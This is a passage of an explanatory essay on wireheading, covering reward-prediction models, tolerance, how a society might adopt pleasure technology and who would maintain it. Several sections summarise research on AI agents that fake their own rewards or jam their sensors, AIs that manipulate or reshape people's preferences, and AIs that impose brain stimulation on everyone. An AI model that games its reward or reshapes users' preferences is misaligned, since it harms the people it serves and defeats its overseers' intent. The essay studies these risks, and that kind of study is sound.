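In Redish's simulations, the artificial part of the signal was only 0.025, compared with an ordinary reward of 1. With enough repetition, it still led agents to choose the drug over larger rewards. They also cut back less on the drug than on natural rewards when they had to give up more to get it.

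Redish thought it highly unlikely that *V* really grows without limit, because the brain compensates. He simulated one remedy, which made dopamine 1% less effective with every dose. In the example above, *V* would then level off at 100, but the signal would also shrink, to 3.7 after 100 steps. This is ordinary tolerance, and the wirehead would lose the constant pleasure. If only *V* were limited, for instance because the connections between neurons could strengthen only so far, the craving would stay finite and the signal would stay at 10. We can't tell from the model which kind of limit a real brain would impose.

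Experiments have since supported the model for some animals and not for others, as Redish recounts in his 2021 review. The model implies that every extra dose, even a small one, raises the drug's value. Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and cut the dose from the other, and the results did not fit the prediction. The model also implies that rats should learn that a new cue predicts the drug even when an old cue already predicts it. With food, rats don't learn the second cue. Most rats didn't learn it with nicotine either, but the ones that responded most strongly to nicotine did, as the model predicts.

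So runaway wanting may affect only a susceptible minority, at least with drugs. We don't know whether the same would be true of an electrode. Runaway wanting may not even require a drug. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* describes simulations in which a large error persists without one, because the agent's internal picture of its situation is too rigid to update.

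Gershman proposes that people choose goals partly by how much positive prediction error they expect from them, which would explain why they don't stay at the end of a maze they have already solved. On this theory, people might walk away from a machine that merely supplied reward, because once everything was rewarding, the error they expected would fall to zero. But this assumes that errors vanish once predictions are accurate, and a device of the kind Redish describes would keep producing errors even then.

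### Pushing the mood or moving the set point

Another model leaves expectations out and describes mood directly:

*dx* = *θ*(*μ* − *x*)*dt* + *σdW*

Here *x* is hedonic tone, *μ* is the set point, *θ* is the strength of the pull back towards it, and *σdW* is the random effect of daily events. *Wireheading Done Right* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2016), an essay that defends one form of wireheading, describes psychologists who applied a more complex version of this model to people's reports of their own emotions. In that version, the set point also shifts with the hour of the day.

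Stimulation pushes *x*, and the effect of a single push decays with a half-life of ln 2/*θ*. If *θ* is 0.1 per day, the half-life is about seven days, and a lift of 5 points shrinks to a quarter of a point after a month. Recalibration changes *μ* instead. If *μ* goes up by 5 points, *x* rises to the new value and stays there.

The distinction is less clear when the stimulation never stops. Adding a constant push *u* to the equation makes *x* settle around *μ* + *u*/*θ*, exactly as a higher set point would, for as long as the stimulation continues. A push of half a point a day would keep this person 5 points higher indefinitely. So under constant stimulation, the case that matters to a wirehead, pleasure fades to nothing in the prediction-error model but lasts in the set-point model. The happiness equation from the gambling study can include both effects, since it adds prediction errors to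 a constant baseline, which *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* treats as a set point.

Constant stimulation might also lower the set point. Redish describes a theory of addiction in which a drug lifts mood, mood crashes as the drug wears off, and the set point gradually falls until the user needs the drug just to feel normal. If stimulation had the same effect, the current would have to keep rising to keep *x* constant, and switching it off would leave the person worse off than before they started.

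Both equations are linear. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) shows that no linear system whose rules stay fixed over time can habituate, that is, respond less and less to a repeated stimulus in the way living things do. In either model, the hundredth jolt feels just like the first after a long enough break. Neither model can therefore produce tolerance that builds up from one session to the next, so we need evidence to tell whether electrodes cause it.

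### Tolerance to electrical stimulation

Gómez-Emilsson claims that electrodes avoid the problem. He writes that drugs set off two kinds of feedback: each dose does less than the last, and coming off the drug brings on the opposite feeling, such as lasting low-level anxiety after too much of a calming drug. Current applied to the nucleus accumbens apparently avoids both, he writes, and the bliss doesn't seem to weaken over time. He cites David Pearce, the philosopher who writes HedWeb's essays on the subject, as support.

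There is little evidence that intense pleasure can be kept constant. One of Olds's rats pressed for stimulation at a steady rate for 26 hours, but its pleasure may still have faded. Rats press faster when each press delivers less cocaine, so a rat that got less from each pulse might even press faster. Other rats, with electrodes further forward in the brain, became sated. Portenoy's patient tampered with her stimulator to get more current, but tolerance and craving would explain this equally well.

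It is also unclear why electrical stimulation would avoid tolerance. Current bypasses the receptors that a drug has to reach, but the cells it excites release chemical messengers onto other cells' receptors, and those can adapt. Pearce's 2026 revision of his HedWeb essay lists several ways the brain brings pleasure back down: it loses receptors under persistent stimulation, adjusts how much messenger its cells make and reabsorb, and inhibits its dopamine cells more strongly. None of these requires the stimulation to come from a drug. Pearce concludes that a lasting escape would ultimately require changing the genome.

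A proper test of whether the pleasure fades would keep the current constant for weeks, measure how much subjects liked the stimulation separately from how often they pressed for it, and check whether their mood dropped below its starting point when the current stopped. Neither Olds's rats nor Heath's patients went through anything like this, so the claim that intense pleasure from brain stimulation doesn't fade is so far a guess.

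### Two designs for lasting well-being

Pearce's proposal, often called "gradients of bliss", would raise *μ* and let *x* keep varying rather than hold pleasure constant. Suppose a person's tone varies around the set point with a standard deviation of 2 points. Raising *μ* from zero to 5 would cut the time they spend below zero from half to about 0.6%, and their good and bad days would differ as much as before.

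The 2026 revision on HedWeb adds that twin studies attribute 40% to 60% of the variation in long-term well-being to genes, and that large genetic surveys have found hundreds of variants that contribute. Each variant has only a small effect, so rewriting them would be an enormous job. Pearce's best argument is that some people already live near the top of the human range, and they think, work and love as well as anyone. This shows that high hedonic tone is compatible with a normal life for those people, but not that a whole population could live beyond the existing range.

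Pearce also wants to raise liking while keeping wanting intact. He accepts that a creature that passively felt good and had no motivation to do anything would be a case of wireheading in the bad sense. As proof that liking and wanting can be changed separately, he cites GLP-1 drugs, developed for diabetes, which seem to reduce cravings without dulling pleasure. But those drugs lower wanting without changing liking, so they don't show that liking can be raised without changing wanting, as his plan requires.

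One result from Daswani and Leike supports Pearce's view that people with a higher set point would still be motivated to act. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change which actions are best, because only the differences between outcomes matter.

Dubey and colleagues describe a case where this goes wrong. If an agent's aspiration level is slightly below zero, an empty square feels like +0.1, so the agent keeps revisiting empty squares and most likely never finds the food. It expects 0 from places it hasn't tried, which makes familiar squares look better than unknown ones. To avoid this, expectations have to rise along with feelings. A recalibrated person would need to assume that untried options are probably wonderful too, or they would stick to what they already know.

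It also matters that the whole range moves. Recalibrating the set point is different from "raising the floor", though Pearce writes of them as if they were the same. If tone couldn't drop below zero, every bad outcome would feel equally neutral. A person whose *μ* is zero would lose the differences across half of their experience, including most of what they use to notice that something has gone wrong.

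Gómez-Emilsson tries to use adaptation to sustain pleasure. He divides euphoria into fast (stimulants, exercise, anticipation), slow (opioids, a hug) and spiritual, and thinks that chasing any one of them alone ends badly. He describes methamphetamine addiction as a failed attempt at fast wireheading. He would rewire the brain so that each kind temporarily dulls the response to itself and makes the next easier to reach, in a cycle from fast to spiritual to slow and back to fast. He imagines two wireheads who work at full capacity in the morning, explore strange and creative states of mind in the afternoon, and relax deeply at night.

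Rotation alone wouldn't work if pleasure were prediction error. Any cycle that returns *V* to its starting value would average zero pleasure, because disappointment in the resting kinds of euphoria would cancel out the enjoyment. The design therefore depends heavily on removing the unpleasant states from the loop, a step Gómez-Emilsson mentions only in passing.

Suppose each kind of euphoria has its own *V* and one step takes an hour. Each kind is on for 8 hours a day at a reward of 10, and its *V* falls over the other 16 hours without any felt disappointment. Pleasure in each session then starts at about 8.9, fades to 4.2 and averages 6.3, and this pattern repeats every day. If the disappointment is felt, the average over the whole day is zero.

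Nobody knows how to remove the low that follows a high. Gómez-Emilsson notes that SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, can soften the low but tend to flatten the high as well. His main data are moods that people logged on a social network, choosing from 176 words. "Hopeful" and "relieved" tended to come between depressive moods and good ones, while "blessed" and "loved" predicted unusually long good spells. That suggests some feelings lead to others. But people who feel blessed may just have better lives, and the data don't include anyone whose brain had been rewired.

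### Which designs leave people acting

A device that holds the error signal constant is the least compatible with an active life, because the value of using it eventually far exceeds the value of everything else. Freezing expectations would avoid this ever-growing craving. If *V* stayed at 0 while a reward of 10 kept arriving, the error would be 10 forever. Daswani and Leike consider an agent like this, which always expects less than the worst possible outcome and is therefore happy at every step. But they point out that it would not act sensibly, because an agent whose expectations never change can't learn which plans are good.

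A mild, constant current is harder to classify. If the set-point model is right and *μ* holds steady, the current would lift every mood by the same amount, and people could keep working and raising children. They would be wireheading, but their society would not be a wireheaded civilization, because its members would still have goals. Pearce's population would be even further from being one. Gómez-Emilsson's wireheads would spend much of each day in states that have little to do with the outside world, but they would still work, and he designed the cycle partly to keep them economically competitive.

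These people's society could still build the stronger devices, and it isn't obvious that they would resist using them. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained simulated agents whose needs build up over time and rewarded them for relieving those needs. The total reward from relief can't exceed the need an agent starts with, so there is little to gain by cheating. Metoyer then added a button that reset every need to zero. The best strategy was to press it once or twice, then do the task of picking up a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Only 2 of 80 agents with the button learned to do the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Most of the agents that failed never settled on a strategy and kept choosing actions almost at random.

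In one version of the experiment, a penalty of 0.1 per press, about a tenth of the reward for finishing, brought every agent back to the task. A penalty of 0.01 brought back only 3 in 20. The comparison with people is loose, because these agents began with no knowledge of their world, while adults would already have habits and plans when they first encountered such a button. Children born into a society that had the button would start out more like Metoyer's agents.

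## How a whole society could come to wirehead itself

Metoyer's agents started with a button within reach. A human society would have to invent the button first, and then nearly everyone would have to press it. People might take it up one by one, a society might decide on it together, or an AI might impose it. These routes would leave quite different numbers of people who refuse. This matters because a society in which a fifth of the people still work, argue and raise children is not a wireheaded civilization.

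### Spread from person to person

Turchin and Denkenberger asked what would make a pleasure technology dangerous to the whole world and not just to its users. Their imagined "super-drug" would work anywhere and hook a large part of humanity for life. It would consist of knowledge alone, or need only parts that anyone can get. Their example is the choking game, in which teenagers cut off their own air for a brief high. It killed at least 82 people in the United States between 1995 and 2007. It needs no dealer, and police can't seize the knowledge of how to do it as they can seize heroin. If millions of people already had brain implants for medical reasons, wireheading might only require a change of settings.

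The super-drug is also easy to use, and it draws users toward higher doses. Turchin and Denkenberger mention tianeptine, an antidepressant that Russia eventually banned, which gives more euphoria as the dose rises. Users have a motive to share, as when an addict gives friends a first dose to sell them the next. The harm comes late, so nothing looks wrong at the start. Amphetamines can make people function better socially for a while, and a first prescribed painkiller doesn't look like the beginning of an addiction. An ideology such as short-term hedonism helps by giving users a justification. The drug also spreads faster than police and health campaigns can respond, much as drinking continued in the United States through Prohibition.

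Past drugs have met some of these conditions, and societies have survived them. Turchin and Denkenberger say this is because addictions either spread slowly, leaving time for countermeasures, or affect only a small part of the population. Opioid overdoses killed about 49,000 Americans in 2017, a disaster but less than 2% of deaths in the country. The worst cases came when a drug arrived suddenly. Alcohol contributed to a steep decline among native peoples of Siberia and America, while France, with its long tradition of wine, has coped far better. In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger thought that an explosion of brain-stimulating technologies could come within 10 to 30 years, perhaps too fast for any such tradition to form.

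Electrodes are still far from meeting the conditions. Turchin and Denkenberger put the cost of deep brain stimulation at $30,000 to $50,000 and the risk of bleeding in the brain at about 3%. Few people would accept that cost and risk for a pleasure they have never felt.

Turchin and Denkenberger consider it very unlikely that stimulation alone would cause human extinction, because it is hard to imagine everybody doing it at once. Most people avoid hard drugs even when they could get them. The variety of artificial pleasures also offers some protection, since a person who pursues many of them ends up living something like an ordinary life. But Turchin and Denkenberger think mass stimulation could help bring down a civilization already under strain, and that extinction might follow the collapse.

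The standard equation for the final size of an epidemic shows why spread alone would leave refusers:

*z* = *s*(1 − e^(−*Rz*))

Here *z* is the share of people who end up as users, *s* is the share who would take to the drug if someone offered it, and *R* is the number of people each user would recruit if everybody were willing. If everybody is willing, about 80% become users when *R* is 2, and more than 99% when *R* is 5. If only 70% are willing, 68% become users when *R* is 5, and the share can't exceed 70% however high *R* is. Even if *s* were 99%, some 80 million people in today's world would refuse, and they would probably have most of the children.

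Heavy use also makes people less likely to recruit new users. An addict who gets friends hooked to sell to them still wants money, but someone who wants only the next pulse has no reason to sell anything. A pleasure technology would therefore spread fastest while its users still had other goals and were not yet full wireheads.

The share of people willing to wirehead could rise, though. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that people who were sure of food and care might prefer constant bliss to, say, suicide, and that people living on a basic income with little to do might turn to cheap stimulation. On present evidence, this route could produce a large wireheaded class supported by everyone else, but it is hard to see how it would produce a wireheaded civilization on its own.

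### Would a planner throw the switch?

Suppose a society has wireheading technology and is deciding whether everyone should use it. The easiest case to start with is a single planner who decides for everyone, because computer scientists have studied that case in some detail.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined an ideally intelligent agent with a "delusion box", which it can program to replace its observations of the world with anything it likes. They then asked which kinds of agent would use the box.

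One kind simply maximizes a reward signal, which can be at most 1 at each step. Let *p* be the agent's confidence that the box exists, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *p*, because the box can deliver a reward of 1 forever. Leaving it alone is worth at most *p r̄* + (1 − *p*), even if everything goes perfectly in the worlds that have no box. So the agent will use the box once

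*p* > 1/(2 − *r̄*)

The threshold is 67% for an agent that averages half the maximum reward and 91% for one that averages 90% of it. A more successful agent must be more confident before it gives in, but it can explore until it is sure, and then it will give in.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also wirehead themselves. An agent with a goal that it checks by observation would fake the observation whenever that was quicker than reaching the goal. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly would feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would refrain, because it can learn nothing from signals it wrote itself. They also argue that if the world can damage the agent's program, then under reasonable conditions the reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A society that reasoned this way would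 wirehead itself and then care only about protecting the wiring.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that an agent can use its observations to build a model of the world, then value what the model describes instead of the observations themselves. Hibbard's dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and was pleased about it. He wanted the dogs to be well, not just to receive signs that they were, so he had a reason to avoid anything that would distort his beliefs about them.

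Hibbard worked through two small examples. In the simpler one, an agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts the value of an on-off variable in the world. The variable holds its value for four steps and then resets at random, so an agent that keeps watching is certain three times out of four and has to guess the fourth, for an average of 0.875 points per step. If it switches on the delusion box, it sees faked observations instead of the variable, and its average falls to 0.5 because the score still depends on the variable itself. Hibbard acknowledged that two examples are not a general proof, and that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would no longer have any reason to keep looking.

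Hibbard proved that an agent won't rewrite its own goals to make delusion attractive, as long as it changes itself only for a strict improvement and nothing outside can tamper with its program. The agent has to judge the rewrite by its current goals, and a successor with different goals will do worse by that standard.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed that an agent's power to change itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how the change will affect its later behaviour and judges the future by its current goals. A "hedonistic" agent fails the second condition. It scores each future moment by the goals it will have then, so its best move is to adopt a goal that anything would satisfy. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it redefine its utility as a constant 1. An "ignorant"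 agent fails the first condition. It uses its current goals but plans as if it would still act on them after the change, so it can accidentally change itself in ways that defeat those goals.

Whether a society chooses to wirehead depends on whether it judges the choice by its present goals or by how satisfied its members will feel afterwards. Suppose that carrying on as before would fulfil 60% of what its members now want, while wireheading would fulfil only 5% but leave them feeling completely satisfied. A planner who judges by present goals compares 60% with 5% and refuses, while one who judges by later satisfaction compares 60% with 100% and accepts. Tomasik (2014) likewise argues that whether organisms and AIs fake their own rewards depends on whether they evaluate an action before or after taking it.

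In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found a gap in Hibbard's reply. An agent that values the state of the world can still wirehead, because its own sensors are part of the world. If its goal is for its reward sensor to read 1, the surest way to achieve that is to jam the sensor. Hibbard's conclusion holds only for goals that ignore the state of the sensor. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that the functions he had in mind were different in spirit from theirs, but they thought a similar argument applied to both.

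The gap matters more for people than for chess programs, because pleasure is a state of the brain and brains are part of the world. A planner who sincerely wants as much pleasure as possible to exist can foresee every consequence of wireheading, judge it by present goals, and choose it without being deluded. So the theory shows only that a clear-sighted society would refuse to wirehead if it valued enough things other than pleasure.

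### Which kind of planner people are

Hibbard thought he would refuse to wirehead himself. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) explained that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that addiction would make him stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now.

Tomasik makes the same point with a sample utility function. It gives a person's own happiness a weight of 1, the happiness of two children and a brother 0.5 each, a spouse's 0.3 and a best friend's 0.1. If that person enters an experience machine alone, the others lose someone who looks after them. If everyone starts at 5 out of 10, and the machine raises its user to 10 while the others drop to 2, the weighted total falls from 14.5 to 13.8, so the person should stay out.

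But the calculation changes if everybody plugs in together. With the whole family at 10, the total is 29. The main objection to plugging in alone is that it would be a kind of desertion, and a collective decision removes that objection, provided people trust the caretaker. The remaining objections rest on values other than happiness, such as knowledge, art and justice. Tomasik counts these among human motives too, but some people care about them much less than they care about their children. A society might therefore agree to wirehead itself even if nearly all its members would refuse to do it alone.

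People also don't stay the same kind of agent from hour to hour. Portenoy's patient judged by her lasting goals when she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but acted like a reward maximizer when she demanded it back. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a suggestion that humans have more control than other animals, since people can stop taking cocaine to eat and sleep. Most likely, people resemble Hibbard's agent when they plan ahead and Ring and Orseau's once the stimulation starts. If so, a society much like ours would probably vote against wireheading, at least the first time and if it were proposed as one large, irreversible change.

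### Getting round the refusal in small steps

The LessWrong essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* shows how the same planner might end up saying yes. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, and he refuses. He is then offered the same sum for a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. He means to stop after five pills, but the Gandhi who decides on the sixth has only 95% of the original reluctance and finds 90% acceptable. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is 5% worse, he eventually loses all his reluctance to kill.

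In a society, the pills could be a series of policies. One might allow implants for chronic pain, the next for depression, and a later one for people who are well but would like to feel better, such as the patient who asked his doctor to turn the voltage up before he went home. If each step cut the weight people give to everything except pleasure by 5%, the most anyone would accept at once, that weight would fall below half its original level after 14 steps and to about a tenth after 45. At one step every five years, 45 steps would take 225 years. Each policy would be acceptable to voters by the goals they held at the time, though the first voters would have been appalled by the result.

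This doesn't contradict the proof by Everitt and colleagues, because Gandhi is their ignorant agent. He plans to stop at five pills and assumes that his changed self will stick to the plan. A planner who foresaw the sixth pill would count all the later pills against the first, and would either refuse it or find a way to bind himself. The essay suggests that Gandhi give his most valuable possessions to a friend with orders to destroy them if he goes past five. A constitution could bind a society in a similar way, but later voters could amend it, and by then they would have less reason to keep the limit.

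A society could drift into wireheading without anyone being offered a pill. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in her 2006 essay *Big Decisions*, distinguished opting for a life-changing course from drifting into one. Our values also shift towards those of the people around us. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values move towards those of their new country. If more people took up stimulation every year, the holdouts would be in much the same position as emigrants, because the society around them would have changed. Tomasik reports a friend's remark that society is already moving somewhat in this direction, with junk food, films and video games that satisfy our drives without serving the purposes those drives evolved for.

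Some of this drift could be learning. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes how a modest law can make a formerly extreme proposal look moderate, an effect also found in experiments with mock juries. It adds that this change of mind may be a good one, as when people who oppose a broad market in human organs reconsider after seeing a limited market work well. Likewise, people might try mild stimulation and discover that their fears were wrong. But stimulation acts on the brain systems they would use to assess it, so a wirehead's approval is weaker evidence than approval from someone who has watched an organ market from outside.

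If a society chose wireheading in a single vote, the losing side, possibly 30% or 40% of the population, would refuse to take part unless the majority forced them. Gradual adoption could draw in many more people, because children would grow up seeing each new step as normal. But communities would move at different speeds, and some would probably set a limit early and keep to it. For almost everyone to end up wireheading this way, generations would have to pass without any large group holding out.

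### An AI told to make people happy

A powerful enough AI could wirehead a society without anyone's agreement. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. Programming languages have no term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it, ultimately in terms of arithmetic and memory addresses. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which the AI does what people asked for in a destructive way they did not foresee.

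IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, summarizes his examples. An AI told to make us smile paralyses our faces into a smile. If its designers rule out interfering with the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. An AI told to make us happy puts electrodes in our pleasure centres and runs them in a permanent "bliss loop".

The frozen smile is clearly a misreading of the AI's goal, but the electrodes might not be. If they gave real pleasure, a hedonist could say that the AI had done exactly what it was told. This is Everitt and Hutter's gap again, except that the goal now refers to somebody else's brain. An AI that only maximized its readings of human happiness could fake the readings and leave our brains alone. For an AI to have reason to wirehead people, its goal would have to refer to the actual state of their brains, as the goal of Hibbard's agent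 refers to the actual state of the world.

The crude outcome in Bostrom's example is less likely now that developers mostly train AI systems on human judgments instead of writing out a definition of happiness. A system that has learned from human writing can also infer that people who ask to be happy don't usually want electrodes in their brains. But a system trained to please people may be able to do so more subtly, by changing what pleases them.

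In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled mathematically a person whose scoring of events depends on a state of mind that an AI's actions can alter. They compared rules for deciding which of the person's scores should count as that state changes. One natural rule is to add up the person's satisfaction at each moment. In one example, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently rates this at −100, but once converted he would rate conspiracy content at +100 each time he is shown more of it. An AI that follows this rule and plans more than two steps ahead will therefore always convert him.

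They also proved a more general result about a person who has two possible states of mind and can't go back after changing. If the long-run average satisfaction after the change is higher than the best achievable without it, an AI that maximizes felt satisfaction will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Suppose someone who dislikes the idea of stimulation gets 6 units of satisfaction a month from ordinary life. Being talked into it would cause them 100 units of distress, and afterwards they would get 10 units a month. The extra 4 units a month would make up for the distress in 25 months. An AI planning a year ahead would therefore leave this person alone, while one planning ten years ahead would start persuading them.

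Shortening the AI's horizon isn't a complete cure. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement now and makes users lose trust later, so a short-sighted system uses it and a longer-sighted one doesn't. Changing whose scores count has costs as well:

- If the AI goes by people's original preferences, it has no reason to convert someone in order to win a better score from them later. But it may also lock those preferences in. Applied to people who were already wireheaded, this rule could lead it to push anyone who recovered back into stimulation.
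- If it goes by people's final preferences, it can do almost anything to them, as long as they approve in the end.
- If it acts only when every self a person could become would prefer this to the AI doing nothing, one objecting self can veto wireheading. In many cases the rule leaves the AI unable to do anything.

They compared eight rules and found serious flaws in all of them. Their cases are small and built by hand, and none involves an electrode, so they show what an ideal maximizer would do under each rule, not what existing systems do. However, they argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time already come close to the rule that converts Bob. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a version that needs no manipulation. As in the Gandhi story, the change would happen in small steps, with people asking an AI to make every situation a little better until they ask only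 for more pleasant experiences.

Imposition could wirehead more of a society than the other two routes. An AI trying to maximize human happiness would have a reason to wirehead even the last person who refused, because that person could be happier. Imposition also removes Turchin and Denkenberger's main reason for doubt, since people would not all have to choose the same thing at the same time. Persuasion would leave some holdouts, but fewer the longer the AI kept trying. All this assumes that the AI controls practically everyone, which is a much stronger assumption than that its goal was badly chosen.

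An AI might also replace people instead of wireheading them. Bostrom considers an AI whose final goal is pleasure as such, which would have no use for human bodies. He suggests that it might build minds consisting of little more than reward circuitry, without memory, perception or language, and let many of them share the same machinery to save resources. These minds would be a form of hedonium. People would survive as wireheads only if the AI's goal were to make those particular people happy, so that it would not accept happier replacements.

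## Who would keep the machinery running

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked his readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in. When he returned to the thought experiment in 1989, he supposed that friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provided them. He could set maintenance aside because he was asking whether anything matters to us besides our experiences. A real society would have to settle who maintained the machines, whether its members had drifted into wireheading, voted for it or had an AI impose it on them.

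### The jobs that can't stop

How much maintenance the society needs depends on whether its inhabitants are biological or digital. Most writers imagine human bodies in beds. In *Digital people would be an even bigger deal*, the blogger Holden Karnofsky considers minds that run on computers and need not age or die. Such minds could presumably wirehead too.

| Job | For bodies in beds | For minds on computers |
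|---|---|---|
| Supply | Food, water, warmth | Electricity, cooling |
| Repair | Pumps, buildings, stimulators | Processors, storage, power lines |
| Medical care | Sores, infections, wasted muscles | Correcting faults in the software |
| Replacement | Births and child-rearing | New hardware |
| Defence against accidents | Fire, flood, epidemics, failed harvests | Fire, flood, loss of power |

Suppose eight billion people have stimulators that last ten years. The caretaker must replace 800 million a year, or about 25 every second. If people live to 80, it must also bring 100 million babies into the world each year and raise them to keep the population steady.

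A wireheaded civilization that neglected its machines could end in a mass awakening if the stimulators wore out first, or in mass death if the feeding pumps did.

The amount of human labour needed depends on how much the machines do. If one full-time carer can support *k* other people, the working share of the population is 1/(1 + *k*). The work could also be split equally, so that everyone does a little.

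| People each carer supports (*k*) | Share who work full time | Carers among 8 billion | Weekly hours if everyone shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 1.6 billion | 8 hours |
| 9 | 10% | 800 million | 4 hours |
| 99 | 1% | 80 million | 24 minutes |
| 999 | 0.1% | 8 million | 2.4 minutes |

The lower rows require a great deal of automation. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. With *k* at 99, each carer on duty would be responsible for about 416 people, and the same workforce would also have to grow the food and make the spare parts. A ward with one nurse on duty for every ten patients needs a working share of about 30% for nursing alone.

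### Taking turns

Sharing the work equally looks attractive in theory because everyone could still wirehead nearly all the time. J. J. C. Smart supposed that his electrode operators would work a few hours a week, and someone who worked four hours would have the other 164 for wireheading.

The difficulty is getting people to stop the stimulation and work. If pleasure works like a prediction error, the weekly shift would be the worst part of everyone's week. Portenoy's patient could manage only short breaks from stimulation. A timer could cut the current on schedule, but that would guarantee only that people are awake, and a few million might spend their shift trying to bypass the timer.

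Very short shifts also rule out skilled work. Twenty-four minutes a week is about 21 hours a year, and nobody could learn surgery or run a power station in that time. A society that took turns would still need specialists who worked much longer hours, so it would have a class of carers after all.

### Working without leaving the bliss

Perhaps nobody would have to give up constant pleasure to maintain the machinery. Pearce's recalibrated people and Gómez-Emilsson's wireheads would keep the pumps running because a failing pump would still bother them a little. But this arrangement avoids the caretaker problem only because these people still have goals, and a society of people with goals is not a wireheaded civilization.

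A harsher version would reward workers with pulses of brain stimulation. Olds's rats crossed an electrified grid for such stimulation, so people might do dull or painful work for it. But a mechanic who got a pulse for every pump repaired would have no reason to prevent breakdowns and some reason to cause them. If a sensor reported the repairs, the mechanic could get the same pulse by tampering with the sensor. If another person checked the repairs, that person would need a motive to check honestly, and a pulse for each inspection would give them a similar reason to cheat.

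### Carers who abstain

The third arrangement leaves most people in bed while a minority stays awake to look after them. With *k* at 99, the minority is 1% of the population. Out of eight billion people, that is 80 million, roughly the population of Germany. They would have schools, courts, love affairs and budget disputes, and they would make whatever history the civilization still had.

The carers would need a reason to keep abstaining. The wireheads could not pay them, because wireheads produce nothing and the carers already control everything they own. Affection might motivate the carers at first, while they were looking after their own parents and friends, but after a few generations they would be washing strangers who had never spoken to them. Someone could force the carers to work, but whoever did so would have to abstain too, and would also need a reason.

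People who think stimulation is wrong would be the most dependable abstainers, but that belief would give them little reason to keep billions of others stimulated. People who think it wonderful would be more willing to serve, but also more likely to quit and be stimulated themselves. If 2% of the carers quit each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in about 35 years, and each remaining carer would have some 200 people to support instead of 99.

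A promise of bliss later is probably the best incentive to work. If everyone lived to 80 and had to serve before starting a life of direct pleasure, keeping 1% of the population at work would require only about ten months of service per person, or a few years with training. Each generation would have a reason to serve as long as it believed the next would do the same. But somebody would still have to raise that next generation, and eighteen years of doing so would keep parents from that life for nearly a quarter of their lifespan.

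### An institution made of AI systems

Lem and Franke don't explain how the machines that look after people in their stories could last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the fullest account of how such machines might last in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), though they weren't writing about wireheading. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. That goal could be keeping a population in bliss.

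The goal itself has to survive. A written text is a poor way to store it, because nobody can ask its writers about a case they never considered. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind instead, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had discussed a wide range of edge cases with the founders. If a new kind of stimulation turned up ten thousand years later, the caretaker could start up the stored mind and ask whether to use it.

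Stored data decays, but copies can be used to correct errors. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, one of its authors calculated how many copies would be needed to preserve data for a billion years, assuming that each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. A single bit would then have only a 0.4% chance of surviving. If the computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets them daily to the majority value, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) has a 99.99% chance of surviving without an error. Three copies would still leave about a million errors. Keeping five such stores in different parts of the world would guard against fires and earthquakes and take 25 times the original storage.

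That scheme assumes a working civilization will supply electricity and replace old hardware. The scheme preserves the caretaker's instructions perfectly, but someone or something still has to carry them out.

Finnveden and colleagues would leave the machinery to AI systems, which would produce the energy and materials, run the administration and handle defence. But an AI has to learn in order to act competently, and learning may change its goals. Error correction can't prevent this, because the goals can change even when every copy is accurate. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often to a tested state, asking fresh copies to judge difficult decisions, having less experienced systems supervise more experienced ones, and taking majority votes among copies with slightly different backgrounds. If some argument still kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could keep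 the systems from encountering it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because complete stagnation would be enough to achieve it. Stagnation would be terrible for most societies, but people in constant bliss wouldn't notice it, so a wireheaded civilization might be one of the easier kinds to preserve.

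### The conditions, and the authors' own doubts

Besides capable machines, the argument requires a large majority of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Someone would also have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a simpler version would be enough, because the systems need only human-level ability and could be slow and expensive if they had no competitors. If nobody solves it in time, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, so without a faithful caretaker people probably wouldn't go on living ordinary human lives.

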